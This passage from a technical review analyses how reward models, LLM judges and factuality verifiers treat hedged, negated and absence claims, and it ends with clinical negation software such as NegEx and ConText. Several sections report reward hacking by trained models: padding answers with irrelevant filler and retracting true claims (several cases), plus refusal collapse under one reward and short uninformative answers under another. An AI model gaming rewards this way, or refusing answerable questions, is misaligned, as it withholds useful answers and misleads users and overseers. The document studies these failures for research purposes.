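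But the correction may go too far. Even on questions where the reward model ranked the correct answer first, the corrected models scored the hedged version of that answer higher in roughly 23% to 45% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. A policy could then increase its reward by hedging correct answers. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy on the corrected scores, so it is unknown whether this would happen.

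Length penalties might also discourage hedging, since a hedge adds words. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that they do but doesn't test this directly.

### Judges that mark hedged answers wrong

Unlike most reward models, a judge can receive a reference answer, which should make an answer's wording matter less. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduces EMBER, a benchmark that tests this. One part has 2,000 answers to factual questions, each with a reference. GPT-4o added common hedges ("I'm not sure") or expressions of certainty, and people checked that the results sounded natural. The other part has 823 pairs of answers to instructions, with only one correct answer in each pair.

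The first two columns of results below cover answers that GPT-4 wrote to the factual questions, 844 of them correct and 156 wrong. The last column shows how often the judge picked the correct answer from a pair, first when both answers were plain and then when only the correct one was hedged. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted, plain → hedged | Wrong answers rejected, plain → hedged | Correct answer picked from a pair |
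|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 → 47.8 | 46.8 → 87.2 | 77.0 → 46.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 → 91.8 | 67.9 → 76.2 | 88.5 → 72.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 → 77.4 | 85.3 → 89.8 | 77.3 → 58.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 → 88.5 | 91.7 → 88.5 | 92.9 → 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 → 73.7 | 82.1 → 88.6 | 93.3 → 88.3 |

Hedging made most judges reject more answers, both correct and wrong. Llama-3-8B accepted 95% of correct answers and 53% of wrong ones when they were stated plainly, but 48% and 13% when they were hedged. The gap between the two rates shrank only from 42 percentage points to 35, so the judge could still distinguish correct answers from wrong ones about as well as before. It had become much stricter, which would have looked like an improvement on a test with only wrong answers.

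Unlike the other judges, GPT-4-turbo became slightly more lenient towards hedged answers on factual questions, but it too penalised them when comparing answers in pairs. Hedging had almost no effect on human judges. Three annotators judged 100 plain answers with 87.3% accuracy, and another three judged the hedged versions with 87.0% accuracy.

Another experiment used Llama-3-70B to compare GPT-4o's answers with those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. The judge preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after hedges were added to them. Not all of this drop reflects new mistakes, because both answers could be correct. If two answers both state that 5 seconds is 5,000 milliseconds, it is reasonable to prefer the one that doesn't express doubt. The last column of the table shows clearer errors, because there the judge preferred a wrong answer.

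All five judges date from 2024 or earlier. The bias was generally weaker in larger models, but GPT-4o's 19-point drop on factual questions shows that size alone didn't remove it. We would need a new measurement to know whether the strongest current judges still have the bias.

### Why guessing pays

Even a grader unaffected by wording can discourage honest doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

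Scoring by accuracy alone can favour the less reliable model. The follow-up paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

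A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. Suppose a correct answer scores +1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −k. If a model has probability p of being right, answering has this expected score:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−k) = p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if p(1 + k) > k. The model should therefore answer only when:

p > k / (1 + k)

| Penalty k | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Expected score of answering at 60% confidence |
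|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

(The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, which is also the figure in the 2026 paper.)

The penalty discourages guessing only if abstaining scores better than a wrong answer. If abstaining scores a instead of 0, the confidence threshold for answering becomes (k + a) / (1 + k). A grader that takes off three points for a wrong answer and also three for "I don't know" has a threshold of zero, so guessing every time is still the best strategy.

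Most of the preference reward models that Fein and colleagues tested usually scored an answer higher without a hedge, whether the answer was right or wrong. A model trained on these scores would be rewarded for sounding certain, however unsure it was. This is a worse incentive than right-or-wrong grading, which gives hedged and plain wrong answers the same score, so the model gains nothing by removing the hedge.

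A rating scale can score "I don't know" above a wrong answer. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes instructions for rating honesty from 1 to 5. A confident answer that is entirely wrong gets 1, an unconfident wrong answer gets 2, and "I don't know" gets 3. If a fully correct answer gets 5, a model gets a higher expected rating by answering confidently than by abstaining when it is more than 50% likely to be right. However, "I don't know" gets the same rating as a confident answer with minor errors, which a user might find much more useful.

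Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust its caution to the stakes. Existing models don't reliably do this. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports a test of 11 models on 1,273 medical exam questions, with "I don't know" as an option and five different penalties. No model ever chose that option. With penalties of 5 or more, every model's average score was negative, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher. Several models did abstain on harder, graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o abstained on 21% of them when the penalty was 100, although at that penalty it should have answered only when more than 99% sure.

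Training can matter more than instructions. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares rewards for models that state their confidence with each answer. A small Qwen model rewarded only for correctness was the most overconfident. Two rewards that also scored the stated confidence produced well-calibrated models. Rewarding calibration alone would not be enough, because a model that always gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless.

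### When hedging pays too well

The same formula shows how giving too much credit for abstaining discourages a model from answering. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and no credit for abstaining, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If abstaining earns 0.5, the threshold rises to 75%, and if it earns 0.9, to 95%. If abstaining earns as much as a correct answer, the model never gains by answering.

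*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a similar effect in a model trained to answer legal questions. The reward depended on surface features of legal writing and had no penalty for avoiding an answer. The paper proves that a policy that never commits to an answer is optimal under those conditions. After training, the model wrote longer answers with more citations and jargon but rarely reached a conclusion. On 84 test questions, the share of outputs in the required format fell by 79 percentage points, which explains the entire loss of accuracy. But many outputs during training also reached the length limit, so some conclusions may be missing because the model ran out of space rather than because it was avoiding an answer.

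Designers can charge for hedges directly. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, guards against policies that hedge systematically to exploit the judge. It counts phrases that match a fixed list of hedges and "either ... or" constructions, allows a number that grows with the length of the description, and multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with each extra one:

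reward × e^(−0.1 × excess hedges)

One excess hedge reduces the reward by about 10%, and five reduce it by 39%. The allowance lets an answer express occasional doubt without penalty, but counting words doesn't measure whether the doubt is justified. A description of a blurred photograph may need more hedges than one of a sharp photograph, but both get the same allowance if they are equally long. Clinical labelling schemes avoid some of this difficulty by recording "possible" as a separate label instead of combining it with correctness in one score.

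Graders that check claims one by one can also penalize abstaining, because an answer with few supported claims has low recall. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an abstention method cut Qwen3-8B's combined VeriScore on long answers from 65.6 to 30.2.

### Robustness tests and reversed meanings

Hedging an answer leaves its content in place, but adding "not" reverses it. A good reward model's score should change sharply when "not" is added and hardly at all for many other changes of wording. Existing robustness tests mostly measure whether the score stays stable when the wording changes.

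reWordBench applies 28 kinds of edit to the prompts and answers in RewardBench, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks. All of them aim to preserve the meaning, or at least which answer is better, so a robust reward model should keep preferring the same answer. Many did not. Changing only how mathematical answers presented the final result reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Wu and colleagues describe edits that alter the meaning as a separate, complementary line of research.

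Two of the edits can add or remove a "not". One appends a meaningless phrase such as "and false is not true" five times. The phrase denies nothing in the answer, so it should not affect the score. The other deletes a random word from the prompt and another from the answer. Deleting a "not" could reverse a statement, but the benchmark would still treat the same preference as correct. A filter discards edited texts that are too different from the originals, but a program that compares general content can rate two sentences as very similar even when they differ by a "not".

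Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. Its accuracy on ordinary chat pairs fell by 7.9 points after the edits, compared with 15.3 points for a model with standard training. This training helps a model ignore irrelevant changes, but it doesn't teach the model which small changes matter. Without examples of reversed meaning in the training data, the model might even learn to treat a "not" as a harmless rewording.

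*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a training method that includes edits that change an answer's meaning. Crome uses a language model to identify qualities that should affect the score, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these qualities, and trains the reward model to prefer the better version. It also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, so that the reward model learns to ignore differences of style when neither answer is relevant.

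Crome defines its edits by the quality they change rather than by grammar. An edit that lowers factuality might replace 1938 with 1936 or turn "did not study" into "studied". Only the second teaches the model about negation, and the method doesn't guarantee that such examples are common. Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, but that average combines chat, safety and reasoning tasks, so it can't show whether the model handles negation correctly.

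### Direct tests of negation

The closest direct test concerns images. *NegT2IBench* (2026) measures how well automatic scores rank pictures generated from prompts that specify something to include or exclude. It uses Kendall's τ, which is 100 when a score ranks the pictures exactly as the reference does, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −100 when they are reversed. Six similarity and reward scores had values between 20.5 and 49.1 for prompts with one positive request, but between −22.2 and 20.7 for prompts with one negated request. Scores with negative values tended to be higher for pictures that contained what the prompt had excluded.

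*NegT2IBench* also tests judges that answer questions about each picture. If a judge answers "yes" to whether a picture contains a dog, it should answer "no" to whether the picture contains no dog. Qwen3-VL-32B reversed its answer for 77.5% of the elements tested, compared with only 40.7% for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The benchmark's own method avoids this problem by storing what should be present or absent in a separate field, so the judge doesn't have to interpret a negated sentence.

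No published study appears to have measured how preference reward models score text answers that are identical except for an inserted "not". The evidence that these models mishandle negated answers is therefore indirect and comes from verifiers and judges. The small verifiers in NegHalu often treated a "not" as a sign of hallucination, and reward models start from similar language models. But a verifier compares a claim with a passage, while a preference reward model usually has only the prompt and the answer, so its error rate could be higher or lower.

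The hedging experiments don't fill this gap, even though Fein and colleagues' hedge, "I'm not entirely sure", contains a "not". Some of the penalty might come from that word rather than from the doubt. A comparison with "I'm only fairly sure" could separate the two, but it would still not show how a reward model scores "Marand did not study in Paris". If the model ignores the "not", it will give this answer and its opposite nearly the same score. If it penalises the "not", it will score "Marand studied in Paris" higher even when that is false.

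## How checking errors become training incentives

Unlike a preference reward model's score, factual precision has a visible formula, so a developer can work out before training which kinds of claim will raise it.

### When an extra claim pays

Suppose an answer has N claims and the verifier accepts S of them. The model then adds a claim that the verifier accepts with probability a. The expected score becomes (S + a)/(N + 1), which is higher than before if:

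(S + a) / (N + 1) > S / N

N(S + a) > S(N + 1)

a > S / N

An extra claim therefore raises an answer's expected score whenever its chance of acceptance, a, is higher than the current score. Whether the claim is true matters only through its effect on a. The table shows how the score changes when the model adds five negative claims to an answer with 14 of 20 claims accepted, a score of 0.70.

| Chance that the verifier accepts each added claim | Expected number accepted, out of 25 | Expected score |
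|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18.5 | 0.74 |
| 70% | 17.5 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 17.0 | 0.68 |
| 6.5% | 14.3 | 0.57 |

The last row uses the rate from NegHalu, where Mistral-7B accepted 39 of 600 faithful negated texts. A model checked by a verifier like that does better if it leaves out negative statements.

Weak answers gain the most from padding because they have the lowest threshold for a new claim to raise the score. In the comparison by Amatya and colleagues, an untrained Llama model with eight billion parameters had an average precision of 0.35 on biographies. An answer with that precision would gain, on average, from any added claim with a better than 35% chance of acceptance, while an answer that already scores 0.95 would lose from claims that pass 90% of the time.

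To see whether the reward favours true negatives over false ones, split a into two parts. Let q be the share of the added negatives that are true, t the chance that the verifier accepts a true one, and f the chance that it accepts a false one:

a = q × t + (1 − q) × f

Replacing a false negative claim with a true one raises the chance that the checker accepts it by t − f. If that difference is near zero, the policy gets almost no extra reward for making its negative claims true. Mistral-7B accepted 6.5% of the faithful negated texts and 3.7% of the hallucinated ones. At those rates, changing all five added claims from false to true would raise the expected score by less than 0.006, while deleting them would raise it by about 0.13. Some of NegHalu's labels assume that a source is complete, so a fairer test might give a larger t.

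A lenient verifier creates the opposite incentive. Suppose it accepts every absence claim for which the search finds nothing. In the earlier example of drug trials in children, the search came back empty for 82% of the absence claims, so adding five such claims would raise the score from 0.70 to 0.72. If the search's recall dropped from 0.6 to 0.2, it would come back empty for 94% of them, and the same five claims would raise the score to 0.75, so a worse search increases the reward for making absence claims.

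Score differences of a few hundredths can steer training. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common version of the group comparison described earlier, divides each answer's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If two answers in a group of four score 0.70 and the other two score 0.74, the lower pair gets −1 and the higher pair gets +1, the same as if the scores had been 0.30 and 0.90. In real groups the answers also differ in many other ways, so a small advantage takes many groups to have a clear effect.

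### Padding with true claims

Amatya and colleagues documented a reward that encourages padding, though the padding consisted of affirmative claims. They retrained five published methods, including one by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. Its main reward term is S/(1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the number of extracted claims. An answer with no claims scores 0, one with a single supported claim scores 0.5, and one with 13 supported claims and no others scores 0.93.

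One prompt requested a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The retrained model replied that it might not have any information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named three famous ones. This reply scored 0.93 on the main reward term. If the model had given only the disclaimer, and the extractor had found no claim in it, the score would have been 0. For another prompt, about a humorist called Shaolin, the model wrote a history of the Shaolin Temple and received a reward of 0.84. Amatya and colleagues left the method's relevance term out of this run, but it would have added at most 0.1.

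The researchers then repeated the training with the relevance term included, and the reward again rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims, which they call filler. However, the trained model didn't clearly pad more than the untrained one. It wrote about 1.1 filler claims per answer on biographies, compared with 1.4 before training, and 4.4 on a set of general instructions, compared with 4.0. These counts are probably too high, because human annotators confirmed only 55% of the "irrelevant" labels on which they agreed with one another. The training also ran for only about a tenth of the original number of steps. The experiment therefore shows that the reward favours filler, but not that the model learned to produce more of it.

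When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with VeriScore as the reward, the model learned to write irrelevant facts and broad statements that were trivially true. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares the overall quality of answers, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. They also tried rewarding the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, which avoids penalising the model when the search returns irrelevant pages. The model exploited this reward too, by writing statements that were correct but less relevant.

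Negative claims would work well as filler under that second reward, because the number of true ones is unlimited (Marand never won an Oscar, never played for Bayern Munich and never governed Riga) and a verifier that checks only for contradictions would pass nearly all of them. This is a deduction from the formula, and neither team reports seeing it.

### When one contradiction cancels the reward

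The binary reward that Chen, Asai and colleagues propose is meant to remove the profit from padding. An answer earns 0 if the verifier finds any contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 1 otherwise. If the verifier catches each false claim independently with probability c, an answer with n false claims earns the reward with probability:

(1 − c)ⁿ

If the verifier catches each of five false claims half the time, the probability that it misses all five is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. For five false absence claims, which it catches only 10% of the time, that probability is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

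Adding a claim can never raise this reward, because an answer without any of the five is certain to pass if the rest of it is sound. But the model still has to write something, and the safest statements are those the verifier rarely contradicts. False absence claims could therefore become relatively more common, even though each slightly lowers the expected reward. If a verifier wrongly found a contradiction in 10% of true denials, an answer with five of them would get the same 0.59, so the model would again get a higher reward by leaving them out.

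How often a verifier catches false absence claims depends on whether the evidence contains the counterexamples. To save time, Chen, Asai and colleagues collected up to ten web pages per prompt before training, using the reference answer as the search query. During training, the verifier, Qwen3-32B, received the eight most relevant passages from those pages. If a reference answer about a drug doesn't discuss its trials in children, the pages chosen to match that answer may well not mention them either. Chen, Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the stored pages may not contain all the relevant information.

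The method worked well by the paper's measures. On biographies, Qwen3-8B went from 30.0 claims per answer to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all of the drop was therefore in claims the evaluation counted as incorrect. The evaluation required support from retrieved text, so it would also have counted true denials and absence claims as incorrect if they lacked explicit support. The totals don't show how many such claims there were.

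"I don't know" earns as much as a correct answer under this reward. The model keeps answering because of a second term, which penalises it for drifting away from the original model. Training maximises:

expected reward − β × KL

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old model's, and β sets the weight of the penalty. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55% of PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22% to 40%. When the prompt required an answer to every question, its accuracy was about the same as before training, so it had not forgotten the facts.

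In one experiment with β at 0.001, the model exploited the reward by giving very short, uninformative answers, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The main run with Qwen3-8B also used 0.001, but the quality of its answers held up, so developers may have to find a safe value by trial and error. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability.

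A standard result shows why a weak penalty is risky. At the exact optimum of this objective, the odds of one answer over another change by a factor of:

e^(difference in expected reward / β)

With β at 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Real training stops long before that point, and GRPO's rescaling changes the numbers. But a small β does little to stop the policy from moving towards one kind of sentence if the verifier is even slightly more lenient towards it.

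### Shorter answers and refusals

A stricter all-or-nothing reward also counts missing evidence as failure. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested one that gives an answer 1 if a judge finds support for every factual sentence and 0 otherwise. The paper compared it with a reward for covering a checklist of points that a good answer should contain, and with a weighted sum of full support (50%), checklist coverage (40%) and being preferred to a reference answer (10%). The results below are averages over four test sets.

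| Model and reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist score | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 21% | 0.46 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41% | 0.33 | 11.7 |
| Checklist only | 10% | 0.55 | 36.0 |
| Weighted sum | 27% | 0.50 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before training | 21% | 0.36 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 51% | 0.16 | 8.6 |
| Checklist only | 15% | 0.53 | 34.5 |
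| Weighted sum | 38% | 0.46 | 17.8 |

Rewarding support alone made both models write less and cover less of what the questions required. In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps. Wang and colleagues added a fixed penalty for very short answers, but the final model still made fewer than half as many claims as the original.

Some of the apparent gain in reliability comes from making fewer claims. On FACTS Grounding, a test in which each question comes with a document, Qwen3-4B went from 9.5 claims per answer to 4.6, and its share of fully supported answers rose from 44% to 81%. If every claim had the same independent chance of being supported, that reduction alone would have raised the share to 67%. By this estimate, making fewer claims accounts for more than half of the improvement, though the estimate is rough because real claims aren't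 independent or equally difficult.

The judge's instructions are especially unfavourable to absence claims. They include the rule "if no clear excerpt supports a factual sentence, label it unsupported." A sentence such as "The report gives no figures for children" may be true and useful, but no excerpt can support it because it describes the whole document. Unless the judge classifies the sentence as not needing evidence, the answer loses its entire reward for support because of one true absence claim.

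Rewards for short answers can lead to refusal. KnowRL, another of the methods that Amatya and colleagues retrained, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. A model therefore scores higher on average by declining unless its chance of being right exceeds two thirds. In four of their five runs, the model refused about 97% to 100% of questions by the final fifth of training. In the other run, which combined initial supervised training with a lower learning rate than in the released code, refusals stayed near 0.2%. All five runs scored answers and refusals the same way, so this incentive alone didn't determine the outcome.

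The metric can hide such a change. KnowRL's published model refused 93% of 500 factual questions, up from 10% for the model it started from, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because the metric leaves out refusals.

### Learning to retract

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained a model to reconsider claims it had already made. The model's retractions and corrections often state that something doesn't exist, so the study is the most direct evidence here about negative claims. The method, RLFR (Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards), takes its main reward from probes that read a model's internal activations.

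To train the probes, Prasad and colleagues had Gemma-3-12B-IT, a mid-sized open model from Google, answer about 20,000 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted nearly five million checkable items from the answers and checked them with web searches. It labeled 65% supported and 23% not supported, and the rest had too little evidence or conflicting verdicts. One probe learned to find checkable claims, and another to estimate the chance that a claim is false.

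During reinforcement learning, the second probe flags a claim if it puts that chance at 70% or more. The model then receives the flagged claim and maintains, corrects or retracts it. It also writes a short continuation, such as "...actually, let me check that", followed by the change. Two more probes, one for corrections and one for retractions, estimate whether Gemini would judge the change successful. That estimate becomes the reward if the text is also readable and specific.

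The full system reduced false claims by 58% when the model wrote 32 continuations for each flagged claim and kept one that the probes rated highly. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the model making fewer errors in the first place, 35 from the effect of inserted corrections on the rest of the answer, and 13 from the corrections and retractions themselves. Without inserted corrections, the model made 63.4 claims per answer after training and 63.6 before, so it hadn't simply learned to make fewer claims. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini's web searches alone would have cost $344,000.

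The next table shows the model's results during training, averaged over three evaluation runs. Each run used one continuation per flagged claim and inserted nothing into the answer.

| Training step | Real errors corrected | Real errors properly retracted | Wrongly flagged true claims left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 37% |
| 60 | 3% | 50% | 5% |
| 96 | 10% | 21% | 0.3% |
| 180 | 12% | 32% | 0.7% |
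| 300 | 13% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 360 | 17% | 36% | 0% |

The model learned to retract errors before it learned to correct them. Both require identifying the error, but a correction also requires the right fact. Prasad and colleagues expected this and designed the reward to favour corrections. The reward scales retraction scores down to 65% and subtracts a penalty that grows while retractions make up more than 40% of the changes. That penalty probably explains why retractions fell so sharply between steps 60 and 96.

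The last column shows a side effect of training. The model initially left 29% to 44% of the wrongly flagged true claims unchanged, depending on the run, but by the end of training it changed all of them.

The reward's design explains this well. Gemini's labels for successful changes cover only claims it had already judged false, so the two reward probes were never trained on changes to true claims. In reinforcement learning, they score changes to every flagged claim, including the true ones. Maintaining a claim gets a reward of 0, while a readable, specific correction gets at least 0.1 and a retraction of the same quality gets at least 0.065. Such a change therefore always gets a higher reward than maintaining the claim, even if the model correctly identifies the claim as true. More accurate probes of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because the model would still get no reward for rightly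 leaving a claim alone. The prompt also tells the model to maintain only claims it is certain about, but that instruction was there from the start, so it can't explain the change.

The model changed every flagged claim, which did limited damage here because most flags were right. At the end of training, an average answer had 9.6 correctly flagged errors and 1.3 wrongly flagged true claims. The model resolved about half of the errors, or about five per answer. If one altered true claim cancels out one resolved error, changing every flagged claim is worthwhile until about a third of the flags are wrong. The 58% figure already subtracts altered true claims.

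#### True and false denials

Prasad and colleagues show 20 randomly selected examples of the trained model's changes. Eleven are outright denials that something exists or is known to exist, and in another five the model writes that it doesn't know of or recognise something.

Some of the denials are correct. In one case, the model cited a 1984 book by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, then wrote that there was "no known book by Valiant titled 'Machine learning'" from that publisher and year. It added that Valiant had presented the work in research papers. Gemini confirmed both points and labelled the error fixed.

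Other retractions are false. In its account of the tax case Eisner v. Macomber, a well-known US Supreme Court decision, the model invented a businessman and a company. It then retracted the case itself, writing that it "does not seem to exist in established tax case law." The model also withdrew a memoir it had invented and attributed to the comedian Marc Maron, but added that Maron had never published a book, though he has published several. Gemini, which had web search, caught both errors.

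The reward probes have no web search. For these examples, the model wrote 32 continuations, and the system identified the most common action among them, then kept the continuation with that action that the probe scored highest. The false denial of Eisner v. Macomber therefore scored highest among the retractions in its batch. Its score may still have been low if the alternatives were worse, but a grader that can't look up the case has little basis for distinguishing a careful retraction from a sweeping one.

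In one example of a wrongly flagged claim, the model had written that a sculptor called Moreau refuses to complete a statue, apparently as an invented illustration of contract law. It then generated the objection that no known sculptor named Antoine Moreau created such a statue. That may be true, but the illustration didn't depend on his being real.

False denials can also spread through an answer. In one answer about the Supreme Court case Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States, the model first corrected a real mistake, then wrote that it knew of no such case. It kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. Prasad and colleagues found this kind of derailment in about 3% of answers.

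The reward may encourage the model to deny that something exists and then add a safe generality. A correction can earn up to 0.95, while a retraction can earn at most about 0.62. Even a correction that fails a stricter test of specificity can earn 0.65. The model can therefore get a higher reward by replacing "I'm not familiar with that book" with "There is no such book; instead, the work appeared in papers". Prasad and colleagues don't report how often the original model used this wording, so it is unknown whether training made it more common.

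An earlier version of the experiment shows the danger of a small t − f. When Prasad and colleagues trained a policy on written grades from a language-model judge instead of the probes' estimates, the policy made more false claims than before. They blame the judge's poor ability to tell good changes from bad ones. They did not repeat the experiment with the final method because of the cost.

### Negative claims over the course of training

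None of these four studies counts negated or absence claims over the course of training. Prasad and colleagues come closest, but they count actions such as retraction, which can be worded as a denial ("There is no such paper") or as doubt ("I'm not familiar with that paper"). The studies did measure the shorter answers, the refusals and the disappearance of "maintain". A lenient verifier might also teach a policy to write more false absence claims, and a strict one might teach it to drop true denials, but these are inferences from the reward formulas and from verifiers' errors in separate tests.

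Overall scores can't settle the question, because a policy could halve its claims, as Qwen3-8B did on biographies, and lose all of its negatives or none of them. Even a count of negatives would be ambiguous, since a fall could mean fewer false denials or fewer true ones. Someone would have to sort the negatives at each checkpoint into true and false, using better evidence than the grader had. Radiology is a better setting for this, because its reports routinely state which findings are absent and some rewards score those statements directly.

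## How clinical text software detects negation

Software that processes medical records had to handle negation long before factuality checkers existed, because doctors routinely write down what they have ruled out. Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Negation Phrases in Narrative Clinical Reports*, ran a simple negation program on 42,160 reports that doctors at a Pittsburgh medical centre dictated in July 2000. The program marked between 39% and 83% of findings as absent, depending on the type of report, and the share was highest in radiology. It marked 98% of mentions of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and 95% of mentions of fracture as absent. If a search for patients with a collapsed lung ignored negation, it would mostly return people whose doctors had checked for one and not found it.

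Doctors also phrase negations in fairly uniform ways. Seven phrases accounted for 90% of the negations, and "no" alone for about half. Physicians checked 813 of the terms that the program had marked absent and agreed in 97% of cases, but in only 63% of cases where the term followed "not". They did not check for negations that the program had missed.

### NegEx

The program was NegEx, which Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (2001). It takes a sentence in which other software has already found the medical terms, and labels each term as negated or not. The original version works in four steps:

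1. Remove the punctuation and replace each known term with a code, so that "chest pain" counts as one word.
2. Set aside false triggers, which contain a negative word but don't deny a finding, such as "gram negative" (a type of bacteria) and "not certain if".
3. Look for a trigger phrase. Most triggers, such as "no", "denies" and "without", come before the term. A few, such as "unlikely", come after it.
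4. Mark the term as negated if no more than five words separate it from the trigger.

The table applies these steps to three phrases from the paper.

| Text | Term | Words between trigger and term | NegEx's label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremities showed no cyanosis, clubbing, or edema | edema | 3 | Negated | Negated |
| No cyanosis and positive edema | edema | 3 | Negated | Not negated |
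| This is not the source of the infection | infection | 4 | Negated | Not negated |

Both examples about edema (swelling) have the same trigger and the same number of words between the trigger and "edema", so no window size could work for both.

Terminating words solve part of this problem. A later version of NegEx, which Skeppstedt (2011) describes in *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text*, has a list of conjunctions that end the trigger's reach. In "She denies headache but complains of dizziness", the software stops at "but" and does not mark dizziness as negated. The word "and" is harder to handle because it can introduce a new statement or continue a list of denials, as in "no fever and chills".

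Terminating words can also mark exceptions, which claim extractors tend to lose. *A controlled trial of automated classification of negation from clinical notes* (Elkin, Brown and colleagues, 2005) describes a system that ends a negation at "other than". If a patient denies any previous heart disease "other than palpitations", the system records the heart disease as absent and the palpitations as present. This works only if the exception follows the denial, so it would not help with the sentence about Ilse Marand that began "Except for one term in Riga".

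#### The original test

Chapman and colleagues tested NegEx on 1,000 sentences from the discharge summaries of intensive-care patients. Half contained a trigger or a similar phrase, and the rest contained no trigger. Three physicians labelled the 1,235 medical terms in the sentences as present, absent or ambiguous. In the evaluation, ambiguous terms counted as not absent.

NegEx found 267 of the 343 absent terms, a recall of 77.8%. It also negated 49 terms that the physicians had not marked absent, for a precision of 84.5%. An older program with only six triggers negated everything from the trigger to the end of the sentence, with a precision of 68.4%. The paper reports a recall of 88.3% for the older program, but only for the half of the test with triggers. The paper's counts imply about 83% for the whole test, so NegEx's recall was closer to the older program's than the published comparison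 suggests. NegEx missed some terms in long lists, where the window ends before the last few findings, and others after phrases such as "no further", which it mistook for false triggers.

A third of NegEx's false negations came from one badly chosen trigger, "versus". A doctor who writes "pneumonia versus bronchitis" is undecided between the two diagnoses, so neither should be marked as negated. The trigger "not" wrongly marked findings as negated in 10 of its 24 uses. Better word lists wouldn't fix those errors, because the software has to account for what the verb means. "We did not treat the infection" and "We did not detect an infection" have nearly the same structure, but the patient has an infection only in the first.

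### Who has the condition, and when

A note can mention a disease without affirming or denying that the patient has it now. *ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended NegEx to cover two more properties of each condition. Every property has a default value, which changes only if the condition falls within the scope of a trigger.

| Property | Default | Other values | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
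| Negation | Affirmed | Negated | "No fever" |
| Time | Recent | Historical, hypothetical | "Patient should return if she develops fever" (hypothetical) |
| Who has it | The patient | Someone else | "The patient's father has a history of CHF" |

(CHF is congestive heart failure.)

ConText drops the five-word window. A trigger normally applies up to the end of the sentence unless a terminating word comes first, and the terminating words depend on the property. In "History of COPD, presenting with shortness of breath", the word "history" marks COPD, a lung disease, as historical. "Presenting" ends the trigger's reach, so the shortness of breath remains marked as recent.

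A physician labelled 1,620 conditions in 90 emergency-department reports to test ConText. For negation, both recall and precision were 97%. ConText found 33 of the 40 hypothetical conditions, about two thirds of the historical ones, and four of the eight that belonged to someone other than the patient. The negation score probably overstates how well the rules work, because other software had already handled some hard cases, such as recognising that "afebrile" means "no fever". One of the remaining errors confused uncertainty with negation, as ConText treated "patient does not know if she has a fever" as a statement that she had none.

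#### Six assertion labels

ConText has no value for "possible". The 2010 i2b2/VA challenge, a competition in reading clinical notes run by a US research centre and the Department of Veterans Affairs, added one. Systems had to give every medical problem in a note one of six assertion labels:

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Present | The patient has pneumonia. |
| Absent | The scan shows no pneumonia. |
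| Possible | This may be pneumonia. |
| Conditional | She gets short of breath when she climbs stairs. |
| Hypothetical | Come back if you develop a fever. |
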